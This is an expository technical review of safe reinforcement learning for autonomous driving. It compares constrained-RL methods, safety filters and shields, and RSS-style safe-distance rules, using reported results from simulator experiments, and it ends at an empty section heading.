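A policy can stay within a limit on total cost and still enter unsafe states. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents LSTC, a method that combines such a limit, as its long-term constraint, with a short-term constraint on the states just ahead. The long-term constraint is $C_\pi\le b$, where $C_\pi$ is the expected discounted cost and $b$ is the limit.

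For the short-term constraint, hand-written rules first classify every state as feasible or infeasible, based on speed, heading, the time left before a collision and other factors. A state is infeasible if danger is present or imminent, even if the car has not hit anything.

A checking network $B$ then looks at a short trajectory $\tau$, made up of the current state and those over the next five steps. Its output should be zero or less if all of these states are feasible and positive if any is not. The network learns from trajectories that the car has driven, with the loss

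$$\max(B(\tau),0)\ \text{if all states are feasible},\qquad \max(-B(\tau),0)\ \text{otherwise}.$$

The loss penalises any positive output in the first case and any negative output in the second. An output of zero has no loss in either case, so the formula alone does not make the network distinguish safe trajectories from unsafe ones.

Five steps also last only half a second at ten decisions a second. In that time, a car at 80 km/h, the top speed in these experiments, covers 11 m, but it needs about 41 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². The time-to-collision rule helps because it can mark a state as infeasible well before contact.

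LSTC gives each constraint its own multiplier, $\lambda_l$ for the long term and $\lambda_s$ for the short term:

$$L=J_R-\lambda_l\,(C_\pi-b)-\lambda_s\,B(\tau).$$

Both multipliers rise when their constraint is broken. The policy update builds on PPO, which asks how much better each action turned out than the policy's average in the same state. This difference is the advantage $A$. LSTC replaces it with

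$$A-\lambda_l A^c-\lambda_s B(\tau),$$

where $A^c$ is the corresponding difference in cost. If the result is positive, the update makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. PPO also limits how much one update can change an action's probability.

Suppose that squeezing past a lorry has a reward advantage of 2, adds 0.5 to the expected cost, and produces a trajectory that the checking network rates at 1. With the initial multipliers of 0.1 and 0.5, the sum is 2 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 1.45, so the policy will squeeze past more often. If repeated violations raise $\lambda_s$ to 3, the sum becomes −1.05 and the policy will do it less often, though the network never prevents the car from trying.

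### Results on unseen maps

Hu and colleagues trained LSTC in MetaDrive on 20 random maps for ten million steps and tested it on 20 other maps. The roads had three lanes, with 12 other vehicles per kilometre of lane, travelling at 30 km/h on average, and frequent obstacles such as cones and broken-down cars. The policy received 49 numbers, including 30 distance readings with a range of 50 m. Each collision or lane departure added 1 to the cost. The test consisted of ten groups of 20 drives, and the spreads are standard deviations across the ten groups.

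The last column of the table shows the cost per arrival, which is the cost per drive divided by the success rate. TRPO-Lagrangian combines the multiplier with trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO that also limits the size of each update.

| Method | Training steps | Success rate | Cost per drive | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 10 million | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 15.25 ± 6.11 | 21.5 |
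| PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 2.56 ± 0.89 | 4.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 1.57 ± 1.06 | 5.8 |
| Recovery RL | 1 million | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 14.18 ± 1.92 | 18.2 |
| Safety Layer | 1 million | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 12.91 ± 1.10 | 17.7 |
| Off-policy Lagrangian | 1 million | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 9.23 ± 4.88 | 12.5 |
| Feasible actor-critic | 1 million | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 3.29 ± 0.50 | 4.8 |
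| Exact penalty | 1 million | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 4.29 ± 0.71 | 5.9 |
| LSTC | 10 million | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 1.31 ± 1.02 | 1.4 |

LSTC's clearest advantage is that its cars reach the destination more often. TRPO-Lagrangian had nearly the same cost per drive, and the difference of 0.26 is well within the spread of either result. But its cars reached the destination in only 27% of drives, and a car that gets stuck has fewer chances to collide. PPO-Lagrangian, the closest method to LSTC without the short-term constraint, did worse than LSTC on both measures, which suggests that the checking network helps.

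The five rows with a million steps are weaker evidence. They match the results Zhang and colleagues published for SafeRL-Kit almost digit for digit, and those policies had a tenth of the training. Their spreads are 95% confidence ranges over five training runs, which aren't comparable with the standard deviations in the other rows. But extra training may explain only part of LSTC's lead, because its reward levelled off after about 1.5 million steps.

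Success here means reaching the destination, with or without collisions on the way. In a separate test on sharp left turns, PPO reached the destination in all 50 runs, but at an average cost of 3.70. LSTC's 91% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 91% of its drives were safe. Its average cost was 1.31, which is more than one unsafe event per drive.

Hu and colleagues ran this separate test in four settings, with 50 drives per method in each:

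| Setting | LSTC: success | LSTC: cost | Exact penalty: success | Exact penalty: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry ramp | 100% | 0.02 | 94% | 0.88 |
| Sharp left turn | 100% | 0.12 | 52% | 0.58 |
| Roundabout | 94% | 0.88 | 72% | 0.60 |
| Intersection | 100% | 0.64 | 86% | 0.46 |

LSTC had the highest success rate in every scenario, but the exact-penalty method had a lower cost at roundabouts and intersections. Hu and colleagues observe that the exact-penalty car often left its lane to avoid other vehicles, so it reached its destination less often. LSTC's collisions at roundabouts clustered at the entrances and exits, where paths curve and cross. Looking five states ahead seems least likely to be enough there, since the danger depends on what another driver does next.

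### Collisions during training

Hu and colleagues present LSTC as a way to make both training and the finished policy safer. In an earlier version of their abstract, they wrote that the short-term constraint was meant to "guarantee" the safety of the states the car explores. In the current version, they use "enhance" instead. The weaker word fits the method better, although in the conclusion they still mention restricting exploration to the safe space "to ensure the vehicle safety".

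The checking network can learn to recognise unsafe trajectories only from trajectories that contain infeasible states, so the car has to enter some of those states. The multipliers and the networks also change only between batches of driving, and an LSTC batch is 20,000 steps. At ten decisions a second, an untrained policy would drive for 33 minutes before its first update.

The training curves show the cost per drive falling quickly to a low level, while PPO's stays above 10 throughout. Hu and colleagues do not report the total number of violations in training, but the test results allow a rough estimate. If a drive lasts at most 1,000 steps, as in SafeRL-Kit, ten million steps make at least 10,000 drives. Even if the policy had been as safe on its first drive as it was at the end, the total cost would have been about 13,000.

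Hu, Hu and colleagues did count training collisions. Their method combines a Lagrange multiplier with a learned world model that predicts how nearby vehicles will move and how risky the next few steps are. They trained it in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on tasks such as unprotected left turns, and compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method, whose reward included only a small collision penalty. Most training runs consisted of 1,000 drives. Averaged over seven combinations of task and traffic, SAC had more than 200 collisions per run, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier had 165, and the new method had 94.

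On the longest route, which includes a roundabout and a motorway entry, the new method collided 284 times in 2,000 training drives, about one drive in seven. The multiplier did not consistently reduce training collisions. At both unsignalled intersections in heavy traffic, SAC had more collisions with it than without it (132 against 110 in one task and 33 against 26 in the other).

### Forecasting the next violation

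A policy might need fewer accidents to learn from if it had an estimate of how close it was to one. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (December 2025) tested this idea on scenes from real roads. They trained a second network to predict how many steps remain before the next collision or road departure. It divides the next 60 steps into 30 intervals and gives a probability for each. The policy receives these probabilities along with its usual observation, and the safety constraint stays the same.

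The training labels come from the policy's own driving, so this network, too, learns from violations that have already happened. After each drive, the algorithm works backwards from every violation and labels each earlier state with the number of steps remaining until the violation.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya used 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes from each of two datasets of recorded driving, Waymo and nuPlan. They loaded the scenes into MetaDrive, with background traffic that reacts to the car, and trained each policy for 3.84 million steps. Each step in collision or off the road added 2 to the cost. They compared five optimisers with and without the forecast. The five were CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-PID (which steadies the multiplier with a feedback controller), OnCRPO (which switches between raising reward and lowering cost) and P3O (which uses a fixed penalty).

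Each cell in the next table gives the result without the forecast, then with it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in either direction.

| Optimiser | Waymo: success | Waymo: cost | nuPlan: success | nuPlan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82* | 2.00 → 1.52* | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90* | 2.03 → 1.54* | 0.72 → 0.66* | 1.57 → 1.15* |
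| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92* | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71* | 2.49 → 5.17* |
| OnCRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60* | 0.92 → 0.74* | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25* | 0.78 → 0.85* | 3.24 → 2.75* |

Adding the forecast lowered the cost for four of the five optimisers on the Waymo scenes. On nuPlan, it more than doubled the cost for TRPO-PID and OnCRPO, and reduced OnCRPO's success rate by 18 percentage points. PPO-Lagrangian became safer on both datasets but reached its destination less often on nuPlan. Only P3O improved on every measure, but its gains did not carry over to unfamiliar scenes. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained it on Waymo and tested it on nuPlan, the forecast reduced its success rate from 0.75 to 0.56.

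CPO showed the opposite pattern. When trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan, it had a success rate of 0.83 and a cost of 0.86 with the forecast. Without the forecast, its success rate was 0.79 and its cost was 2.13. The version with the forecast also did better on nuPlan than the one trained on nuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that Waymo's busier and more varied scenes prepare a policy better for new places.

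These results give a developer little basis for predicting whether the forecast would help a new optimiser in a new city. The significance tests compare results across the 1,000 test scenes, so they don't account for variation between training runs. Each method had only four runs, and a different set might have changed which methods did best.

The forecast helped more clearly with noisy sensors. With random noise in the distance readings, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with the forecast stayed below 3. This matters for training without a realistic simulator, since a simple one usually provides clean readings. But as Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge, the noise was independent and bell-shaped, while rain or a dirty sensor produces other kinds of error.

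The original human drives, replayed in the simulator as the reference for good driving, had an average cost of 0.16 on the Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan. The lowest cost of any policy trained and tested on the same dataset was 1.15 on both datasets, about 7 times the human figure on Waymo and 16 times on nuPlan.

### What carries over from a simulator

All these experiments trained their policies in a simulator, where collisions were harmless. They add evidence that a training simulator need not be photorealistic, since constrained policies learned to balance progress against avoiding collisions from the distances, positions and speeds that MetaDrive and SUMO provide. However, the policies were tested only in the same simulators they were trained in.

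There is no obvious reason why a penalty method that collides 94 times per training run in SUMO would collide less when trained on real roads, where its observations are worse and other drivers are less predictable. The first serious crash might also end the training.

A developer could reduce the danger by counting near misses as cost. LSTC's rules already mark a state as infeasible when a collision is close, so a car on a test track could learn from violations without hitting anything. But the limit would still apply to average cost, and some near misses would turn into crashes. The policy could also go through the most dangerous part of its training in a simple simulator before moving to the road. This is plausible because LSTC's costs fell early in training, but after ten million steps its policy still averaged more than one unsafe event per drive on maps from the same generator as its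 training maps. On a road, some other component would have to stop those unsafe actions before the car executed them.

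## Simulator experiments: filters that check each action before it is carried out

A safety filter, also called a shield or safety layer, can stop an unsafe action, but it is only as reliable as the model it uses to predict each action's outcome.

Krasowski (2024) explains in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that verifying the policy itself before it drives is usually infeasible for cars. Developers would have to check the policy in every traffic situation that could occur, and again after each update, whereas a filter only has to check the car's current situation.

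### One control step

At each step, the policy proposes an action $u_p$ and the filter predicts what would follow from it. If the prediction is safe, the car carries out the proposal. Otherwise, many filters look for the safe action closest to it:

$$u_s=\arg\min_u\ \|u-u_p\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\ \text{passing the safety check}.$$

Engineers call this step projection. If no action passes the check, the car starts its fallback manoeuvre.

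For example, suppose a robot can set its velocity directly and is 2 m from a wall. Its filter uses a CBF that limits the approach speed to half the remaining distance per second. The policy proposes moving at 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. Projection cuts the approach speed to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged.

A car cannot change its velocity at will, so its filter may have to check a whole trajectory. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* describes such a filter. The policy proposes steering and acceleration for the next two seconds and replans every 0.4 seconds. The filter first computes the reachable set of every other vehicle, which contains all the states the vehicle could be in after a given time if it stays within stated limits. Some limits are physical, such as a maximum acceleration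 of 11.5 m/s², and others are legal, such as a ban on reversing. The filter then computes where its own car could go and removes every position that another vehicle might occupy.

In the space that remains, the filter looks for the trajectory closest to the proposal. It plans the car's speed first and its steering second, because two simple optimisations are faster than one complicated one. The trajectory must also end in a terminal set. On a motorway, this mostly means keeping a safe distance. For a car at speed $v$ behind another at speed $v_l$, with maximum decelerations $b$ and $b_l$ and a reaction time $\delta$, the distance is

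$$d=\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}+\delta v.$$

Wang and Althoff use 0.3 seconds for the reaction time and 11.5 m/s² for both decelerations. A car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s must therefore leave a gap of at least 21 m.

If the filter finds no safe trajectory, the car continues along the last one that passed the check. If the car reaches the end of that trajectory before the filter finds a new safe one, an emergency planner brakes or accelerates as hard as the car can.

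### What each filter must know

The main types of filter differ in how much of the work their designers do in advance.

| Filter | What it must know | What it computes at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete shield | The effect of each action on a short list, and a test for unsafe states | The outcome of the listed actions, until one passes |
| CBF filter | A barrier function, and how actions change it | The nearest action that meets the barrier condition |
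| Predictive filter | A vehicle model with an error bound, a terminal set and a backup controller | A plan of several steps that ends in the terminal set |
| Online reachability analysis | A vehicle model, the road layout, and physical and legal limits on other road users | The space others could occupy, and a safe trajectory through the rest |

Discrete shields are the easiest to build. Most of the driving studies that Wang and Althoff reviewed let the policy choose from a list of actions. Wang and Althoff point out that such a policy often needs a separate planner to turn its choice into a trajectory, and may drive worse because the best action may not be on the list.

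A CBF filter can be very fast, but it needs a suitable barrier function, which is difficult to find. Predictive filters need less preparation but more computation while driving. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) described this trade-off in *Safety Filtering While Training* and chose a predictive filter for their experiments.

Wang and Althoff compared their method with a CBF filter that Wang had developed earlier for motorways. They fed random actions to both filters and varied the length of the planned trajectory from 0.04 to 4 seconds. The CBF filter caused more collisions and road departures as the plans got longer, while the reachability filter caused none at any length. The CBF filter assumed that the cars ahead would brake as hard as possible in their own lanes. In one example, this assumption was adequate for 0.4 seconds but did not account for a lane change within a second.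 However, Wang had designed the CBF filter to check a single step, so the comparison is evidence against using it for long plans but only weak evidence about CBFs in general.

### Online reachability on recorded motorways

Wang and Althoff trained their policies with PPO on highD, a dataset of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways. They divided the recordings into 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds each. They removed one randomly chosen vehicle from each scenario, and the policy had to drive from that vehicle's starting point to its destination among the other recorded traffic. This setup needed only a simple simulator.

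Before training, Wang and Althoff tested the filter with random actions. The car reached its destination in 23.8% of scenarios and ran out of time in 47.1%. Another 11.5% ended in a collision that they attribute to other vehicles. In the remaining 17.6%, the filter found no safe trajectory at the start.

Wang and Althoff removed the 464 scenarios, about one in six, in which the filter could not find a safe speed profile from the starting state, and used the other 2,352. Each scenario began from the state of a real driver in ordinary motorway traffic, so many drivers probably follow more closely than the safe-distance formula permits.

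Without the filter, the policy crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of its training. With the filter, it never caused a collision or left the road in training, and it learned much faster. Wang and Althoff show the reward only as training curves, and conclude from them that the filter does not impair the policy's performance.

The filter is meant to provide legal safety, meaning the car causes no accident as long as other drivers obey traffic law. About 14% of the random drives that had a safe start still ended in a collision. Log replay may have caused some of these collisions, but the test cannot show how many. The simulated car also followed the same simplified equations that the filter uses for planning, so the experiment did not test what happens when the filter's vehicle model is wrong.

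### Two discrete shields in CARLA

Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, used much simpler filters, called shields, and also tested the policies without them. Every 1.5 seconds, the policy ranked a short list of actions, and the vehicle carried out the highest-ranked one that the shield allowed. One shield predicted the state after each action and checked whether that state was safe. The other allowed actions within a range around the action chosen by a cautious policy already known to be safe.

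Zoon trained five policies with each shield on two tasks in CARLA. In one task, the car had to stay on an empty straight road, and in the other, it had to follow other vehicles in a single lane. During training, policies with either shield had no collisions, while policies without a shield crashed on both tasks.

Zoon then removed the shields and tested each policy in 100 drives. In traffic, the policies trained with a shield had no collisions and averaged 6.0 m/s. Those trained without one had 0.2 collisions per kilometre and averaged 5.5 m/s. The policies trained with a shield were also faster than the cautious policy that one of the shields relied on. The cautious policy averaged 5.2 m/s in traffic and drove at less than half their speed on the empty road.

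This is encouraging, but the test was short. Each drive lasted at most 30 seconds, so the five policies trained with each shield covered at most about 90 km. In traffic, the correction rate (the share of steps at which the shield changes the policy's action) had fallen by the end of training, but not to zero.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose a policy proposes accelerating at 4 m/s², the filter allows only 1 m/s², and the car earns a reward for the step. The learning algorithm has to attribute that reward to either the proposed action or the one carried out.

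PPO has to train on the proposed action because it is an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from actions that the current policy has chosen. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore record the proposed action together with the reward and next state that the executed action produced. In effect, the policy learns to drive a car that has the filter built in. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from another controller's actions, so they can train on the executed action and treat the filter as an expert to imitate.

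Crediting the proposed action can make a policy dependent on its filter. In the example above, proposals of 2 and 4 m/s² both result in 1 m/s² and earn the same reward, so the policy has no reason to prefer the safer one. A penalty for corrections gives it a reason:

$$r'=r-\alpha\,\|u_p-u_s\|^2.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the policy loses nothing for proposing 1 m/s², 0.1 points for 2 m/s², and 0.9 points for 4 m/s². Unlike most of the penalties in the previous section, this one gives the policy feedback before anything has gone wrong.

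Zoon trained the policy with an off-policy algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Whenever the shield overruled the policy, Zoon stored two experiences. One contained the executed action and its actual result. The other was an invented experience in which the policy's preferred action ended the drive with a reward of −1, as if the car had crashed. Zoon also tried adding a term to the training loss that penalises high value estimates for blocked actions. Both methods taught the policy to avoid proposing unsafe actions.

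### Training with a filter and then removing it

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured these effects on a simulated drone that had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the limits. Their predictive filter predicted 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds. The training method combined filtering with a correction penalty, and started every flight from a state the filter had confirmed as safe. For comparison, they trained policies without any of these measures, and penalized some of them by a fixed amount for each violation.

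The table shows averages over five training runs and 100 starting points. The return is the total reward for following the path, before penalties are subtracted, and cannot exceed 250.

| Training method | Training steps in violation | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
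| Filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha=100$ | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Filtering removed nearly all violations during training. The few that remained came from deliberately softening the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Training with the filter also produced a slightly higher return than adding a filter to a finished policy. A policy trained without the filter may repeatedly choose actions that would exceed the limit, and the drone moves jerkily as the filter blocks each one.

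The last column shows how much a policy can depend on its filter. With $\alpha=1$, the policy had the best return with the filter on but lost 85% of it when the filter was removed. With $\alpha=10$, removing the filter did not change the average return, although the spread of results grew from 14 to 50. Every method still broke the limits in tests without the filter, though less often with a larger penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the filter.

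In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train policies in simulation with a control barrier function (CBF) filter and an additional reward for proposing actions that meet the barrier condition. The finished policy then runs without the filter. They tested the method on simulated navigation tasks and on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They prefer to run the filter only during training because a humanoid has limited computing power and only a noisy estimate of its own state.

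Yang and colleagues report that the robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that caused policies trained without their method to fail. Together with Zoon's tests and the drone results for $\alpha=10$, this suggests that a policy can learn to behave well without its filter if it is penalized for corrections during training. But the filter's guarantee does not hold without the filter, so a car that learns on the road would have to keep its filter for as long as it explores.

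### Objections to filters

Filters can be too cautious. Krasowski gives the example of an urban intersection where standing still is the only action the filter can verify. However, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that training with a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the performance a policy eventually reaches. If the filter allows every action that the best safe policy would take, the learner can still find that policy. In the paper's experiments, soft actor-critic performed as well with filters as without them, and in one task CPO earned a substantially lower return than the filtered policies.

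The designer still has to build a permissive filter. Wang and Althoff simplify the shape of their safe set to speed up the calculation, and the simplified set still covers about 92% of the original area on average. Their filter's caution therefore probably comes more from its assumptions about braking and other drivers than from this simplification.

Wrong models are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, the car needed a gap of 21 m to the vehicle ahead. If it could brake at only 6 m/s² while the vehicle ahead could still brake at 11.5 m/s², it would need 57 m. The usual response is to plan with a bound on the model's error. Krasowski notes that engineers can often estimate a suitable vehicle model from recorded drives.

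But choosing the error bound may involve a compromise. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues prepared policies for a real drone, the largest model error they measured was about two and a half times the bound they gave the filter. They regarded the largest errors as outliers, and a bound that covered them would have made the filter more cautious. They again trained the policies in simulation, and also varied the drone's dynamics and added noise. The filtered policies violated the limits in 2.7% to 11.9% of steps, depending on the correction penalty, compared with 0.22% in the first experiment and 47.7% for policies trained without a filter or penalty. The softened limits may account for some of these violations, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the error bound.

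Perception errors are harder to bound. Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 0.1 m in their car's position and 0.1 m/s in its speed. Such margins help with imprecise measurements, but if the perception system misses a pedestrian, the filter may approve a path through that person. The filter could treat every hidden area as occupied, but this would slow the car down and would not help when the system fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view. These experiments did not test missed detections. Zoon's shields, for example, took the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles from CARLA.

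Checking every action also takes time. Wang and Althoff's filter needed 473 milliseconds per check on average, but their car replans every 400 milliseconds. A simulator can be paused during a check, but a real car driving at 30 m/s would travel 14 m. The slowest step was predicting the other vehicles' motion, which took 185 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff expect a version written entirely in C++ to be faster, and Krasowski reports that two other filtered learning methods ran in real time on hardware.

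The extra computing time is easier to accept during training in simulation. In the first drone experiment, the filter made each training step about five times slower, but the policy reached a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer steps. The later experiment used a more detailed simulator that took longer to compute each step, so filtering added only about 14% to the computing time. A filter therefore adds proportionally less time when the simulator is slower.

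### Returning control to the policy

Most filters check whether an action is safe but not whether the policy can cope with the state that follows. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, address this for already trained policies. They define a policy's feasible set as the states from which it would stay safe indefinitely. A state outside this set is recoverable if a different sequence of actions can bring the car back into the set without an accident.

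Their method leaves the original policy $\pi$ unchanged and adds a correction $\delta$, which a gate $g$ switches on or off:

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s).$$

One neural network estimates whether the original policy would stay safe from the current state, and another estimates whether the state is recoverable. The gate opens when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1. It stays open until the first estimate rises above 0.9, a higher threshold that keeps it from closing too early.

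In one nuPlan scenario, a vehicle pulled out from the side as the car approached a red light. The original policy braked and collided with it. The corrected policy accelerated slightly in three short phases and passed with a gap of 53 cm. A fallback that always brakes could not have produced this maneuver, although such a small gap leaves little room for error on a real road.

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The correction, which acts only in certain states, made 117 of these safe but caused failures in 13 scenarios that had been safe before, leaving 140 failures. Retraining the whole policy with reinforcement learning fixed almost as many of the original failures but caused 593 new ones.

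Guan and Li also prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and exact knowledge of which states are feasible and which are recoverable. In the experiments, the gate relied on learned estimates, and more than half of the original failures remained.

The method could make a policy safer before it drives on a road, and it gives filters a better rule for when to return control. Training still requires a simulator, because the networks learn which states are dangerous from simulated drives that include crashes.

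## Scenario tests: how the form of a constraint decides where a policy can drive

Every safety constraint contains assumptions about brakes, tyres and other drivers, and these determine which manoeuvres a policy can carry out. A filter designed for worst-case behaviour by every driver may never let the car join a busy road. Weaker assumptions can allow the car to join, but safety then depends on other drivers behaving as assumed. The effect of these assumptions is clearest in the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead.

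### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules in mathematical form. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars* (2017). The rule for following another car works like the safe distance in Wang and Althoff's filter, except that the car behind, at speed $v$, may keep accelerating at $a$ for its response time $\delta$ before it brakes at $b$. The car ahead, at speed $v_l$, brakes at up to $b_l$. The gap must be at least

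$$d=\max\Big(0,\ v\delta+\tfrac12a\delta^2+\frac{(v+a\delta)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}\Big).$$

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before braking, then needs another 55.1 m to stop. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², it stops within 25 m, so the gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If the car ahead can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, and a gap of about 15 m is enough.

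A car that merges at the same speed needs this gap both to the vehicle ahead and to the vehicle behind. With a car length of 5 m, it needs 86 m between the two vehicles if cars may brake at 8 m/s², and 36 m if they brake at no more than 4 m/s². In dense traffic where drivers leave two seconds, or 40 m, a policy that assumes the 4 m/s² limit can merge into any of the spaces, but one that allows for 8 m/s² can't merge unless another driver makes room, and a slip road may end before that happens.

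Ordinary cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, so the looser limit relies on drivers rarely braking that hard. If the car ahead does so when the gap is 15 m, and the car behind reacts as the formula assumes, they collide with a speed difference of about 12 m/s. The stricter limit also causes trouble after the merge, because a 40 m gap leaves room for other drivers to cut in, and the car has to drop back each time.

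### When other drivers break the rules

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, uses a simpler version of this distance in the motorway CBF filter that Wang and Althoff later used as a comparison. It sets the response time to zero and assumes both cars can brake equally hard. The required gap is then zero whenever the cars travel at the same speed, whereas the 0.3 s response time in Wang and Althoff's later work would require 6 m at 20 m/s. The simpler version makes merging easy, but a real car cannot respond instantly.

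The policy may change lanes only if the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane are both safe. Otherwise, the filter treats the lane marking as a boundary the car must not cross.

Another driver can still make every action fail the check. If a car cuts in and leaves a gap that is 10 m too short, the original constraint requires the policy's car to restore the safe distance within one time step of 0.04 s, which no brakes could do. Wang's filter then relaxes the constraints. It no longer requires a full safe distance to the vehicle behind, only that the two vehicles don't touch. It also allows the car more time to recover, and looks for an action that balances a quick return to safety against staying close to the action the policy proposed.

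Wang trained policies on 40-second scenes from highD, a dataset of German motorway recordings, and tested them on about 900 others. A second test used SUMO, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

| Policy | highD: reached goal | highD: collisions | SUMO: reached goal | SUMO: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.4% | 3.1% | 88.0% | 0.9% |
| Filter | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% |
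| Filter and penalty for corrections | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |

On the recorded motorways, the filtered policy was safer and reached its goal more often. In reactive traffic, it reached its goal much less often than the policy without a filter. Much of that loss probably comes from the policy rather than the constraint, since the policy with a correction penalty reached its goal 82.4% of the time under the same constraint. Without its filter, the policy with no correction penalty left the road in 34% of the SUMO tests, which suggests that it had learned to steer towards the boundary and rely on the filter to stop it.

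The zero collision rate on highD comes from at most ten hours of driving. That is enough to show a clear improvement over 3.1%, but far too little to measure how often the filter would fail on real motorways.

### Causing no accident and being in none

Like Wang and Althoff's filter, Wang's aims only for legal safety. RSS also defines safety by responsibility, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by other vehicles, for example, has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. If all drivers followed the RSS rules, there would be no collisions, but a driver who breaks them can still hit a car that follows them. RSS still requires a car to avoid an accident caused by another driver if it can do so without causing a new one.

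Counting only the collisions that a car causes can give a very different result from counting all of them. Wang and Althoff attribute every collision in their test with random actions to other vehicles, so the first count would be zero.

Counting only at-fault collisions can also hide poor driving. A policy that brakes sharply for no reason may be hit from behind repeatedly, yet a simple rule that blames the rear driver would never find it at fault. *OnCue*'s cautious planner, which stopped sharply, had some of this problem. But log replay exaggerates the problem, so a fair test would use reactive traffic and report all collisions alongside those the policy caused.

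### Urban intersections

Intersections are harder because the paths of several cars cross, and the filter has to calculate when each one could arrive. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, trained policies on about 4,800 scenes from inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections. Every 0.4 seconds, the policy chooses a lane, a direction and one of seven accelerations. Before each choice, the filter keeps only the combinations that leave the car able either to brake to a standstill or to accelerate out of the intersection and then stop.

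For each nearby vehicle, the filter calculates where its path could cross the car's own and the earliest time it could get there, then treats that area as occupied from that time. A vehicle 40 m from the crossing point and approaching at 10 m/s would take 4 seconds at constant speed, but only 2.15 seconds at the filter's acceleration limit of 8 m/s², with no cap on its speed. A stationary car that has to travel 20 m to clear the area needs 2.24 seconds at the same acceleration, so the filter makes it wait, although most drivers would have time to cross.

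Krasowski and colleagues tested the lane checks and the intersection checks separately. Each cell shows the share of test scenes in which the policy reached its goal, then the share in which it caused a collision.

| Safety checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lanes only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
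| Intersections only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

With the lane checks, the policy reached its goal more often and caused fewer collisions at two of the three sites. With the intersection checks, it reached its goal less often at all three. Only the two combined prevented all collisions caused by the policy, but the car then failed to reach its goal in at least 70% of scenes. Krasowski and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to conservative settings and expect the filter to allow more driving once it takes urban traffic rules into account.

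The results also come from an easier version of city driving. Krasowski and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists, gave the policy exact positions, and removed scenes that started in a state the filter could not verify. They also left out a more complex junction because the filter did not consider its signs and traffic lights, so the filtered car mostly stopped and could not reach its goal.

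### Constraints learned from human drivers

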